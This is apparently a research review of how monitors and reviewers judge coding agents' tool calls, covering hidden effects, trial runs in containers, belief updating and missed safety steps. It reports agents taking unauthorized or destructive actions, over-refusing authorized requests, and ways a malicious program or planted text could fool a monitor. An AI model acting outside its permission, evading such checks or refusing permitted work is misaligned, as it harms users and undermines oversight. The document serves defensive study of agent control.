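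The facts that had made no difference to misses before now became useful. These are the average miss rates in the common procedure:

| What the reviewer receives | Original request | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Request and tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| Tool outputs added | 62% | 2% |
| Current owner and status of targets also added | 59% | 1% |

Automatic reviewers can approve unauthorized job cancellations when they don't see who owns the job. The cancel command often contains only a job number, while the owner appears in the output of an earlier query. With the original requests, reviewers without tool outputs missed 55% of out-of-scope cancellations. They still missed 60% when told to protect other people's jobs, because they could not identify the owner. Adding the outputs reduced the figure to 4%. A rule against deleting production volumes would fail in the same way for volume V. Claude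 Code and Qwen Code withhold the outputs needed to identify the owner, and six of their nine remaining misses were cancellations of this type.

Codex had a different problem, which was that its reviewer approved some actions it had rated as poorly authorized because the damage seemed tolerable. The reviewer rates how well the user's request authorizes an action and, separately, how risky the action is. In one run with the rules stated, it gave low authorization ratings to 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. It blocked all 46 of these that it also rated as high risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated as medium risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. More information would not fix this. The product would need a rule that blocks actions for low authorization alone.

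Stating the scope also changed what the agents did. Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks in each product with the sentence included, and no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Qwen Code improved less, from 21% to 49%, partly because its agent kept trying to write memory files and its reviewer kept refusing. A clear instruction may therefore be more useful for guiding the agent than for helping the reviewer, but these runs can't show how well the reviewer would have caught an out-of-scope action, since no agent proposed one.

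### How far the finding carries

The improvement is close to a best case because Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the reference answers, so every rule was correct and complete. They did not test partial or mistaken rules, or whether users could write correct and complete ones before seeing what the agent would do. The evidence on misses comes from one set of operations tasks, with no attacker trying to get past the reviewer.

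*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) offers some support from a product setting. It tested general rules that a company could write once and reuse. Beno, who works for a company that sells such a system, had models check synthetic tool calls against rules such as "permanently deletes data". With one-sentence definitions, the model Jev detected 89.3% of the hazards and interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. Adding examples of what each rule does and does not cover raised detection to 98.2% and cut interruptions to 4.8%. Detection improved in all 23 models that Beno tested this way. But the scoring excluded labels that nobody could decide from the call alone. These and other exclusions made up about 1.5% of the total. The study therefore shows that clear boundaries help a reviewer judge evidence it already has, but it does not cover aliased cases.

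A study of agents running without a reviewer supports the idea that an unclear target is the main problem. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 2,208 versions of 69 operations tasks. When the instruction identified one target, 68% of the runs in which the agent acted completed the task safely. When the instruction could refer to several targets, 9% of such runs completed it safely and 75% touched a wrong object. Telling the agents that the system was shared or in production made almost no difference to how often they acted (64.0%, against 65.5% for contained systems).

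The effect of stating permission varies more. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that differed only in whether they included a paragraph stating what the user consented to. In 76 scenarios on Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6, removing that paragraph raised the share of runs with out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%. In a larger set that also varied the prompt style, the files and other features, the difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points. Qu and colleagues regard the 17.1-point difference as an upper bound for tasks especially sensitive to consent. Overall rates also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. *SNARE* (2026) reports unauthorized extra actions on about one in five harmless requests, but its scenarios were designed to provoke them.

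*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests hidden permission with 135 pairs of tasks in which the request, the document and the target are the same and only the permission differs. For example, the user has the necessary right in only one version, or the document's instructions come from a verified colleague in one version and an unknown outsider in the other. Ten models acted as agents and had to carry out the authorized version and refuse the other. Without the permission information, the two versions were identical to the last character, and the models got both right in only 5.8% of pairs. They carried out about 60% of the unauthorized requests and failed about 39% of the authorized ones. These error rates add up to about 99%, close to the 100% that the error bound predicts when TV is 0.

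The models got both versions right in 49% of pairs when the user's rights and the source of each document were included. Nearly all the improvement came from refusing unauthorized requests. They still failed 37% of the authorized ones, whereas false blocks had nearly disappeared in the study by Yang and colleagues. The tasks differ, and an agent can fail to finish a job for reasons that don't affect a reviewer, such as running out of turns. But in 22% of the failures that Siu and colleagues examined, the model refused because the material was sensitive, such as personnel records, without citing any limit on what the user was allowed to do. Codex's reviewer made the opposite mistake when it approved actions outside the user's rules because they seemed minor. In both cases, the model judged whether an action was permitted by how much harm it might do.

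## Can a reviewer judge a command without seeing what it does?

*Shall We Approve?* opens with an example of perceptual aliasing in which a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes "make clean && make". The command's effect depends on a project file called the Makefile, which lists what "clean" deletes. Depending on the workspace, that could be only the build folder, which the next command recreates, or the source code and the repository's whole history. The user's permission is clear, since nobody who asks for a rebuild wants the source code deleted, but the reviewer doesn't know whether the command will delete it.

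Such cases also occur outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 52 of them, part of the cause was a filter that checked a command's text instead of its effect. Another 31 involved approval prompts that gave the user too little information. For instance, a prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. People choose which incidents to publish, so these counts do not show how common the problem is.

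### A trial run before approval

*Shall We Approve?* presents Caper, a system that runs each command first and then decides whether to keep the result. It works as follows.

1. The agent works in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files and programs and no network access. When the agent proposes a shell command, Caper saves a snapshot of the container.
2. Caper runs the command there and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or contact a server. The agent does not see the output yet.
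3. Caper condenses this record into a report of at most 8 kilobytes. The report lists changed files, connection attempts, output and any reads of credential files. For small text files it includes the changed lines. If data could have left through the output or a connection, the report also names the files that the same process had read beforehand.
4. A separate language model, the approver, reads the user's task, the conversation so far, the command and the report, and decides whether to allow the command.
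5. If the approver allows it, Caper keeps the changed container and passes the output to the agent, so the command runs only once. If the approver blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try another way.

In one recorded case, the agent tried to run "python3 scripts/check-deps.py", a dependency check that came with the project. The report on the trial run showed that the script had read a file of credentials and tried to reach three network addresses, neither of which could be seen from the command itself. The approver blocked the command. The raw record was 165 kilobytes long, and the report was 3.4 kilobytes. The trial run adds about half a second to an allowed command and one and a half seconds to a blocked one.

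### Dangerous tasks and their safe twins

Caper's developers tested it on pairs of tasks that differed only in what the command did. They took 13 small projects from Zhong and colleagues in which a user asks the agent to run a tool, for example to deploy the project or format its code. They rewrote each tool to do its job but also delete or overwrite a file it should leave alone. They put the harmful code in a readable script, in a script called by a Makefile, at the end of a chain of scripts, or in a compiled program without its source. Each of the resulting 102 dangerous tasks has a safe twin with the same request, the same command and the same files apart from the tool's code, so blocking the twin's command is always a false block.

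The error bound implies that a reviewer that learns nothing about the tool's code should block both commands in a pair equally often. Existing reviewers did nearly that. Auto mode, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna instead of an Anthropic model, blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the harmless one in 3.9% of the twins. Both figures were 2.0% for the rule-based checker CARE and 8.8% for the safety model TS-Guard. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and the harmless one in 1.0% of the twins.

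The developers then varied what Caper's approver received, keeping the same model (also GPT-5.6 Luna).

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | – |
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

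Agents sometimes inspected a tool and avoided it, or failed to run it, so the harm column is not a miss rate. Even with no approver, 28% of the dangerous tasks ended without harm.

When the approver saw only the command, it blocked every twin that ran a bare script or a compiled program, and almost none that used "make". It was judging by the kind of command, which was unrelated to danger in this test. Showing it the full dialogue reduced harm but increased false blocks, so much of the improvement came from greater caution.

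The report of observed effects accounted for most of the approver's success. An approver that received only the command and this report, without the user's request, let 1.0% of the dangerous tasks end in harm and blocked no twins. This result also shows that the harms were blatant. A tool that replaces a source file with the single comment "// removed" looks wrong whatever the user asked for. The twins therefore test hidden effects with almost no doubt about permission, whereas the tests of unstated rules by Yang and colleagues did nearly the reverse.

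### Why predicting the effects was not enough

In the prediction test, a model told the approver what to expect from a command without running it. The model read the command and the files it referred to, such as a Makefile, following references up to three levels deep. Harm fell to 3.9%, at least as low as with observation (the difference is four tasks). But the approver still blocked 63 of the 102 twins, as many as with the dialogue alone.

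Compiled programs explain part of this. The predictor could not read them, and the approver blocked all 24 of their twins. But the approver also blocked about half of the twins with readable code. *Shall We Approve?* attributes this to the uncertainty that a prediction leaves. One suspicious line is enough to justify a block, but a prediction that nothing bad will happen may have missed something. The absence of the weaker "prod" tag in the running example was inconclusive in the same way. Watching a run damage no files is much stronger evidence of safety, at least for that run.

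The details of the report matter too. When the report left out the changed lines, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%, entirely because the approver missed more overwritten files. Without those lines, a deletion is still obvious, but an overwritten file shows up only as a change in file size. The approver must also be able to use the report. With a weaker model as approver, the report of observed effects cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm did not fall (25.5% without the report and 33.3% with it).

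### Showing the effects to the agent afterwards

Zhong and colleagues had already built YoloFS, a system that observes the effects of commands. It keeps an agent's file changes in a staging area, shows the agent a summary after each command and lets it return to an earlier snapshot. The user reviews the remaining changes before they reach the real files. In their own test of 11 tasks with hidden damage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, it saw the changes and accepted them. For instance, when a deployment script deleted the source folder, the agent treated this as normal for a deployment.

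On the 102 dangerous tasks, 35.3% of the YoloFS runs ended in harm. The agent, a smaller model called GLM-5.3-Flash, restored an earlier snapshot in 66 runs, and only 3 of those ended in harm. It never did so in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. Restoring a snapshot usually undid the damage, but the agent often failed to see that it was needed. An agent that has just chosen a command and is trying to finish a task may be a poor judge of whether the result is acceptable. Only 22.5% of the tasks were completed safely under YoloFS, compared with 60.8% under Caper.

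This comparison is somewhat unfair to YoloFS. The 35.3% measures damage in the staging area before the user's final review, and a careful user would catch some of it. The reproduction also blocked nothing, whereas the full design can prompt the user before a program reads a sensitive file. The result is better evidence against relying on the agent's own judgement than against staging its changes.

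### Results on a broader benchmark

*SABER* covers a wider range of dangers than the twins. Its 716 tasks include malicious instructions hidden in project files, ordinary requests with a tempting but risky shortcut, and requests that a warning in the workspace reveals to be unsafe. Resetting a database, for example, may be routine in development but disastrous in production. In the benchmark's own tests of 13 models without a reviewer, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, caused harm in 54.7% of the runs where it acted.

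Caper's developers tested it on the 682 tasks that need only shell commands. They also corrected scoring errors, such as counting a search for a file-copying program's name as running the program. With GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, 19.7% of tasks ended in harm without a reviewer, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. The other existing systems ranged from 15.0% to 21.2%. Caper also had the lowest rate under the original scoring, at 9.0% compared with at least 16.0% for the others. These rates are not comparable with the 54.7%. Without a reviewer, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a rate of 79.6% in the original study and 52.7% in this one.

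Part of Caper's advantage over auto mode came from the surrounding software. When Caper replaced Claude Code's built-in reviewer, with the same agent and approver model, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. Caper also reduced the share of tasks completed safely, from 57.4% without a reviewer to 48.6%, and raised the share that the agent declined or paused before any harm from 9.1% to 19.1%. SABER has no safe twins, so it cannot show how many of Caper's blocks were unnecessary.

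The gain also varied by type of harm. Information leaks occurred in 18.5% of the relevant tasks with auto mode and 4.3% with Caper. For destroyed data, the figures were 13.0% and 14.3%, so Caper had no advantage. This is plausibly because a leak is suspicious once someone sees it, while a report of deleted records does not show whether the user wanted them deleted.

### Where a trial run stops helping

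A rollback restores only the container. It cannot recall a message or undo a change on another company's server, so Caper turns the network off. The report can then show that a command tried to contact a server, but not what the server would have done. In the running example, a trial run of the request to delete volume V would show an attempted connection to the cloud provider and perhaps the file that held the access token. If that file was unrelated to the task, as in the PocketOS case, this might be reason enough to block the request. But the report would be the same whether V held staging or production data, so it would not change the monitor's belief about V or its decision to block.

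SABER does not measure this problem, because it simulates network services and leaves out cloud permissions. Designers have proposed several ways to handle remote effects. *ShellVis* (2026), which describes a tool that previews shell scripts, suggests pausing before a remote effect and showing it to the user, who could approve it or type in the reply they expect so that the script can continue. A typed reply reveals only what the user already believes about the server.

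Other systems try to reverse remote changes after they happen. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this works only if a compensating action exists and succeeds. Railway, for example, allows a deletion to be reversed within 48 hours. This reduces the harm of a wrong approval, though it gives the monitor no information about V. If the other figures in the running example stay the same, allowing the call becomes the better choice once that harm falls below 245 units.

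Some programs behave differently from one run to the next. When Caper allows a command, it keeps the run it observed rather than executing the command again, so the command can't behave differently in a second, unseen run. The same program may still act differently later because of the date, chance or the machine it runs on. Caper reviews later runs by the agent, but nobody reviews the program if the user later runs it on a production server. The approver's instructions mention changes that set something up to run at a later build or startup, but the approver can catch these only if the report shows them.

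Harm can also be spread over several commands that each look acceptable. In SABER's tests, between 5.7% and 37.6% of the runs that counted involved harm that built up over several steps, depending on the model. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and later asks to send that file. A report on the sending step alone would show an ordinary file going to an approved recipient.

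Human reviewers also decide better when they can see what an action will do. Eighty volunteers reviewed requests whose danger was not visible in the request itself, along with some whose danger was. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. A full log of earlier events lowered this to 32.5%. Adding a sentence that stated the combined effect, such as "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows", lowered it to 24.2%, although this last difference could be due to chance.

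Neither of the benchmarks used to test Caper includes an attacker who adapts to it. A malicious program could detect the container and behave well inside it, or wait until later to do harm. An attacker could also plant persuasive text in a file, which would reach the approver through the changed lines in the report. Anthropic withheld tool outputs from auto mode's reviewer because of this danger. Caper instructs its approver to treat the report as evidence and ignore any commands in it, but the experiments do not show how well this works against someone trying to defeat it. The low harm rates have therefore been shown only for careless agents and fixed traps.

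### What operating-system records add to an agent's log

System-call records can also help someone who reviews a session after it has ended. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 agent sessions in two ways. One record held the system calls, and the other held the transcript and the list of tools offered to the agent. They trained or prompted ten detectors to pick out the sessions in which an attack had succeeded. Their measure is the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious session above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. These are the averages over the ten detectors for three of the twelve kinds of attack:

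| Attack | Transcript and tool list | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets silently copied into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Secrets read directly from a credential file | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Misleading references planted in retrieved text | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |

When a tool copies a secret into a log, the transcript shows neither the read nor the write, so a detector that sees only the transcript does little better than guessing. Planted references, by contrast, change what the agent writes but leave little trace in the operating system. Each type of record can therefore look the same whether or not some attacks occur, even though the other type can reveal them. Adding system calls to the transcript improved the average score for all twelve kinds of attack.

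Some of the advantage may come from how King and colleagues labelled the sessions. They counted an attack as successful when a rule found its effect in the captured records, and for some attacks that rule used system calls. The records also need interpretation. The standard rules of Falco, a widely used monitoring program, scored only 0.565, and on the most useful measurements the typical malicious session looked like the typical harmless one. King and colleagues also assume that the agent does not tamper with the recorder. The detectors judge finished sessions, so an alert can lead someone to replace a stolen password but cannot prevent the theft.

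### Stopping commands with unknown effects

A monitor that can neither observe nor predict an action's effect can block the action. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks each tool call against a formal policy. In one of the paper's two benchmarks, each tool has a reviewed description of what a call to it can change, and the monitor blocks any call whose effect it cannot work out from that description. It blocked 5,792 calls for this reason, including 2,728 general shell commands, for which the descriptions gave "no complete effect plan".

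The monitor cut the success rate of direct prompt-injection attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of harmless tasks that agents completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Most of that loss occurred because the experiment gave agents no permission to change anything. Of the 1,918 harmless tasks that agents completed only without the monitor, 992 first failed because of a refusal to register a medical patient, 810 because of missing permission or approval, and only 67 because the monitor could not determine an effect.

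The rule would probably disrupt far more work in everyday coding, where agents do much of their work through shell commands. It would block "make clean && make" in both workspaces, including the one where the command deletes only build files. Sankar and colleagues proved that their monitor applies its policy correctly, but the protection also depends on the monitor receiving accurate facts about the system it guards. If an inventory wrongly listed volume V as staging data, a policy that allowed staging deletions would let the call through.

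## What does a monitor gain from the history of earlier steps?

Before an agent asks to delete volume V, it has usually run other commands, read configuration files and listed the account's contents. Its *trajectory* is the full sequence of its actions and the observations that followed them. Two situations that look identical when the agent requests the deletion may have looked different ten steps earlier, so a monitor that records the trajectory can sometimes distinguish them.

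A few years after Whitehead and Ballard named the problem, McCallum used memory in this way in *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning*. In one set of tests, a simulated agent moved through mazes and perceived only whether there was a barrier on each of its four sides, so many squares looked alike. The agent stored every step it took. To work out where it was, it searched for the past moments with the longest run of preceding actions, observations and rewards that matched its most recent ones. It learned two of the mazes in about a twentieth of the steps an earlier method needed, and it learned two others that the earlier method had not solved.

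McCallum also explained why a fixed window, such as the last five steps, is a poor form of memory. If the window is too short, the aliased states still look the same. If it is longer than necessary, the number of distinct histories to learn about grows exponentially. Most tasks also need different amounts of memory at different points. The program did not always find the best policy, mainly because it could not distinguish meaningful differences between histories from noise. A monitor reading a log has the same difficulty and needs a rule for how much weight to give each line.

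### The belief update

In a POMDP, the monitor uses Bayes' rule to update b(s), its belief that the state is s. After the agent takes action a and the monitor receives observation o, the monitor calculates its new belief in three steps.

1. Predict. For each possible new state s′, add up the ways of reaching it: the sum over all s of T(s′ | s, a) × b(s). T is the transition model, which gives the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a.
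2. Weight. Multiply each result by Z(o | s′, a), the probability of receiving o if the new state is s′.
3. Normalize. Divide by the total, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

In the running example, suppose that a tool output earlier in the session may contain a warning sign, such as a table of customer names. The sign appears with probability 0.6 if V holds production data and 0.1 if it doesn't. Reading the output does not change V, so the prediction step leaves the belief at 2%. The other two steps give these results, which the monitor compares with its threshold of about 0.5%:

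| History | Weight for production data | Weight for staging data only | Belief | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reading | 0.02 | 0.98 | 2% | Block |
| One warning | 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012 | 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098 | 10.9% | Block |
| One clean reading | 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008 | 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882 | 0.90% | Block |
| Two independent clean readings | 0.008 × 0.4 = 0.0032 | 0.882 × 0.9 = 0.7938 | 0.40% | Allow |

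A single reading is exactly as informative as the weaker "prod" tag discussed earlier, so it can never change the decision on its own, but two readings can. If the monitor allows the call only when both are clean, it misses 16% of the dangerous calls and blocks 19% of the harmless ones. Its expected loss falls modestly, from 4.9 units per call to 4.1, and it can now let most of the harmless calls through.

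A warning changes the odds of production data more than a clean reading does. One warning multiplies the odds by 6, while one clean reading multiplies them by 4/9. After a single warning, the monitor would need four independent clean readings before it could allow the call.

The prediction step matters when the state can change between readings. Suppose a nightly job copies production data into 0.2% of staging volumes. A monitor that had two clean readings yesterday should raise its belief overnight from 0.40% to 0.60%, which is above the threshold again. This step is easy to forget. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, acknowledge that an earlier version of their algorithm left it out and produced wrong beliefs whenever the state could change.

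### Why the belief can replace the log

A monitor that keeps its belief up to date does not need to keep the log. The expected loss from allowing or blocking is an average over the possible states, weighted by the belief. The probability of each future observation also depends on the past only through the belief. Two logs that lead to the same belief therefore lead to the same best decision now and the same best response to whatever comes next. For example, if V does not change, the belief is 5.2% whether a warning came before or after a clean reading. Statisticians call such a summary of the log *sufficient*.

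Chattopadhayay and Halder also prove that the belief is the smallest summary of this kind. A monitor can recover the belief from any other summary that it can update step by step and that predicts the hidden state and the next observation as well as the full log does.

Both results assume that T and Z are correct and that the list of states includes everything relevant to the decision. If the decision also depends on what the user permitted, a belief about the contents of V is not enough. The monitor then needs separate states for "staging data, deletion permitted" and "staging data, deletion not permitted". This is why tool outputs in the study by Yang and colleagues reduced misses only when the request stated the user's rule.

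The history doesn't help the monitor if each log line is as likely when V holds production data as when it doesn't, because each step then multiplies both weights by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged.

### When two readings are really one

Multiplying the weights for successive readings is valid only if the readings are independent given the true state. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) states this condition for the repeated update. Two readings can fail to meet the condition even if each is accurate as often as the monitor assumes.

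Suppose the agent checks V with two tools that both read the same inventory. The second output always agrees with the first, so the correct belief after two clean outputs is still 0.90%. A monitor that treats them as independent arrives at 0.40% and allows the call. Of every 1,000 calls, 890 would show clean outputs, and 8 of those would destroy production data. Including the loss from blocking harmless calls that show a warning, the total loss is about 8.5 units per call. Blocking every call would lose only 4.9 units per call, so counting the same evidence twice makes the monitor perform worse than it would with no evidence.

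Even partial copying can reverse the decision. If the second reading repeats the first in more than about 18% of cases, and the monitor can't tell which, two clean readings leave the belief above the threshold. Agents often reread files, restate earlier results and rerun checks, so their logs contain a lot of repetition. A monitor that counts reassuring lines without checking where they came from will tend to become too confident, as a majority of reviewers does when they all rely on the same piece of evidence.

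### Keeping the belief outside the language model

Chattopadhayay and Halder built a program that keeps this account for a language-model agent. It stores T and Z as tables and updates the belief after each step. The model receives only the resulting probabilities, so the log's length, order and wording cannot influence its choice. An operator can also inspect the belief behind each decision, which is harder when a model draws its own conclusions from a transcript.

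They tested the engine with the older model GPT-4o on a standard exercise, the Tiger problem. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Listening deducts 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. As in the running example, one reading is not enough, because opening a door after a single reading loses 6.5 points on average. Opening it after two readings that agree gains about 6.7.

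The agent with the engine listened 1.45 times on average and opened the safe door in 38 of 40 episodes (95%). Chattopadhayay and Halder compared it with an agent that saw only the latest observation and with one that kept a written summary of its beliefs. The summary did not change the agent's actions. Both agents opened a door on the first turn in every episode and succeeded in 32 of 40 (80%).

However, this result is weaker than it looks. The ranges for average reward overlap, and a second run of the same configuration, done for another comparison, succeeded in only 21 of 25 episodes (84%). In the second environment, the agent had to find and attack vulnerable computers in a network of six, using scans that were sometimes wrong. The abstract reports higher returns in both environments, but in this one the agent with the written summary had the highest average (7.9, compared with −2.8 with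 the engine and −5.4 with only the latest observation). The uncertainty was too large to support any ranking.

The study also omitted its planned comparison with an agent that reads the whole log, so it cannot show whether an external belief is better than just reading the log. Someone must supply the probabilities, and for volume V the figures 0.6 and 0.1 would have to come from records of many past volumes. If they were wrong, the engine would calculate a precise but wrong belief.

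Other designs don't need hand-made tables. *LAMB* (2026) trains a network to compress the history into a fixed-size record, with one part common to all the possible situations and several weighted alternatives. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) writes the belief as a list of claims, each with a phrase for how likely it is, and criticises earlier text summaries for keeping only the most likely state. That omission could be serious for a monitor, because the summary "V holds staging data" would be the same for a 0.90% risk and a 0.40% risk, although the monitor should block in one case and allow in the other.

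### Predicting where a run is heading

*ProbGuard* uses recorded histories to estimate what the agent will do next, which a belief about the present does not show. In its example, a household robot turns on the stove and then goes to fetch a parcel. Turning on the stove and leaving the kitchen are both fine, but the robot must not stay away for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

In this method, an expert chooses a few true-or-false facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of these facts is a state. The program counts how often past runs moved from one state to another and turns the counts into probabilities, which gives a *Markov chain*. In the example, the robot turned on the stove in 31 of the 184 recorded moves from the state where it was in the kitchen with the stove off, so the estimated probability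 of that move is about 17%. While the robot works, the monitor calculates the probability that it will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold. It can halt the robot, or it can add a warning to the robot's instructions and let it reconsider.

The tests used simulated household tasks and an agent running on the small model GPT-4o mini:

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
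|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest halting rule prevented 94% of unsafe outcomes but also 82% of task completions. If the halted runs would otherwise have ended in the same proportions as the unmonitored ones, its miss rate was about 6% and its false-block rate about 82%, for a total of 89%. The other thresholds give totals of 79% to 89%, so halting did only a little better than stopping runs at random. Warning the agent worked much better, cutting unsafe runs by about two thirds while keeping four fifths of the completed tasks.

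In seven simulated driving scenarios, the monitor warned before every violation. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violations. A threshold of 0.7 gave the longest warning, 38.66 seconds, but a false-alarm rate of 100%. The monitor learned each chain from only 30 recorded runs. By the paper's calculation, estimates within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence would require 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks.

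*ProbGuard* assumes that the monitor can observe the chosen facts, so it does not address perceptual aliasing by itself. The monitor could learn that agents that delete volumes during a cleanup often go on to delete the volumes' backups, but it would need another way to determine what V contains.

### Can a model keep track by reading the log?

All this extra software would be unnecessary if a language model could form an accurate belief by reading the transcript, and there are reasons to expect that it might. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) studied transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The networks were trained only to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by a process with hidden states, but their internal activity came to represent the probabilities of those states. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric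 structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes the same pattern in recurrent networks, an older design. Training encourages networks to track the hidden state because doing so improves their predictions.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for such beliefs in general-purpose models playing games with hidden information. They trained simple statistical probes to extract the hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from the models' internal activity. In four of five tests, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers. But the internal beliefs overweighted the first and latest events, and over long games they drifted from what Bayes' rule requires. The models also used these beliefs poorly, since acting optimally on them would have improved the result in about 95% of games. A monitor could similarly detect a warning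 sign in the log and still approve the action.

Other studies find particular distortions:

- *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) reports that models consistently give too little weight to older evidence. In the running example, a warning followed by two clean readings should leave the belief at 2.4%. A monitor that had forgotten the warning would put it at 0.40% and allow the call.
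- Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, gave models matched intensive-care records in which the patient's breathing got better or worse. The models reacted more strongly to deterioration than to equivalent improvement, and changes to the prompt did not make their updating reliable. A monitor with this bias would block too much after a false alarm.
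- Jiang and Efroni (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models were better at inferring the hidden quantity, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of what would happen next.

Filbry and colleagues dispute the conclusion that models need outside help, arguing that separate software for updating beliefs may no longer be necessary. They tested models on invented protein-identification problems for which they could calculate the correct belief after each experiment. Models that answered without reasoning generally broke Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the correct beliefs exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could run code, they also came close on problems with no exact solution.

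Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the models and in how long they could think. Sobotka and colleagues took their internal measurements from open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters, which had to choose a move without writing anything else. Current monitors may resemble these models or ones that reason first. Most of what Claude Code's reviewer approves passes at its first stage, which involves no reasoning, so the results for models that do not reason are the relevant ones for that stage.

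A good result on the protein problems also covers only part of a monitor's job. Those problems have a fixed set of hypotheses and a definite probability for each experimental result. An agent's log does not include the figures 0.6 and 0.1, or a note that two outputs came from the same inventory. The evidence suggests that a strong reasoning model can do the arithmetic of belief updating, but it does not yet show that the model can judge how informative a line in a log is. External software would have the same problem, because someone has to give it the probabilities.

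### Safety steps that nobody took

History can also reveal problems that no single action shows. Some are harms that build up over several acceptable steps, such as the copied invoice rows in the study by Hossain and colleagues. Others come from something the agent failed to do. For example, an agent might copy a database to a shared folder as a precaution, then finish its work without deleting the copy. Making the copy was reasonable, and failing to delete it was not an action that a monitor could block.

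*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *obligation* for a required safety step that the agent has not taken. In one of the paper's examples, an agent added a "Remember me" option to the login page of a backup program. The option worked and the tests passed, but the agent had not made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login cookie could still give access.

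To estimate how common this is, they examined coding tasks where the agent produced working software, and had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the safety failures. With GLM-5.3 as the agent, 56.9% of these runs left an obligation unfulfilled and 30.0% included a forbidden action. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.6% and 33.5%. The boundary between the two categories is debatable, since leaving an expiry check out of a login system could also count as writing insecure code. But a monitor that checks only whether each command is permitted would probably miss the fault either way.

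Feng and colleagues then built a test from 240 real agent runs. In half of them, the agent left one to five obligations unfulfilled, 339 in total. The other half were runs of the same tasks in which the agent left no obligations unfulfilled. In typical failures, the agent left sensitive data exposed, kept a permission active for too long, or left signing keys where someone could misuse them. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the labels, and two software engineers corrected them. The engineers agreed on the complete list in 82.2% of cases before they discussed their differences.

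Fourteen existing models read the task and the full trajectory and listed what remained to be done. The table shows a selection of them, along with a model that Feng and colleagues trained for the purpose:

| Model | Obligations found | Complete and correct lists | Runs with obligations flagged | Clean runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.0% | 9.2% | 93.3% | 20.8% |
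| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.8% | 9.2% | 90.8% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 32.2% | 10.0% | 63.3% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3Guard (safety model) | 5.6% | 0.8% | 29.2% | 16.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (safety model) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ObligationGuard (trained for this) | 57.5% | 21.7% | 85.8% | 10.8% |

The strongest general models were good at detecting that something was missing. Claude Opus 4.8 missed 7% of the runs with obligations and wrongly flagged 21% of the others, far better than any monitor could do without useful information. Naming everything that was missing was much harder. The models trained to recognise unsafe content or actions did worst, and Llama Guard 3 never reported anything.

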